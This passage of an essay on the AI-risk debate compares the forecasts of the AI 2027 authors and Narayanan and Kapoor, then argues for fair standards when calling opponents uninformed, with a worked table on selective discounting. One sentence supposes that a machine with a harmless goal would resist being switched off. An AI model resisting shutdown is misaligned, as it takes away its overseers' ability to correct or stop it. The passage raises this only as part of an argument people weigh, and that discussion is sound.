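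They also agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, and that the world would not be normal at all if AI reached that point within ten years. They disagree about whether it will happen that soon. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for such a system, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

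Each group had to describe the other's views in words that the other would sign. This is close to the test of understanding, which nobody has yet given to a large sample of AI researchers. Both groups passed and still disagreed enormously about the long run, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of each other's arguments, though other people's may. The article was probably easier to agree on because it includes little about how likely extinction is.

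It also shows what might change each group's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* team reports that it has moved its median dates back by two to four years since April. Such admissions were not easy for either group, because the public already saw them as the "slow" and "fast" sides of the debate.

### When a charge of ignorance is fair

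Someone who calls the other side uninformed should be able to name the error, as in "the argument doesn't require malice," rather than just say "read the Sequences" or "learn computer science." The other side can then answer, and an outsider can look up who is right.

The error also has to affect the conclusion. Suppose Tyson does think the argument is about evil machines. Correcting that mistake should change his mind if it is his only objection, but might change nothing if he also thinks people will always be able to supervise such machines. The accuser could find out by asking him for two estimates of the risk, his current one and one that assumes a machine with a harmless goal would still resist being switched off. A sceptic could ask a worried person the same kind of question about gradient descent.

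Anyone who discounts opponents for being uninformed must also discount uninformed allies. Suppose 100 people are worried about AI and 100 are not, and that 70 of the worried and 60 of the others can't explain the argument for the risk. Discounting everyone who can't explain it leaves 30 people who are worried and 40 who are not.

| Opinions left out | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
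| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Uninformed people who are not worried | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Uninformed people who are worried | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| All uninformed people | 30 | 40 | 43% |

Either side can produce a large majority by testing only its opponents' expertise. Someone does this if they dismiss Pinker for not knowing the arguments but then cite a poll showing that most Americans fear AI, or if they dismiss Yudkowsky because he has never trained a large model but then recommend Cegłowski's talk.
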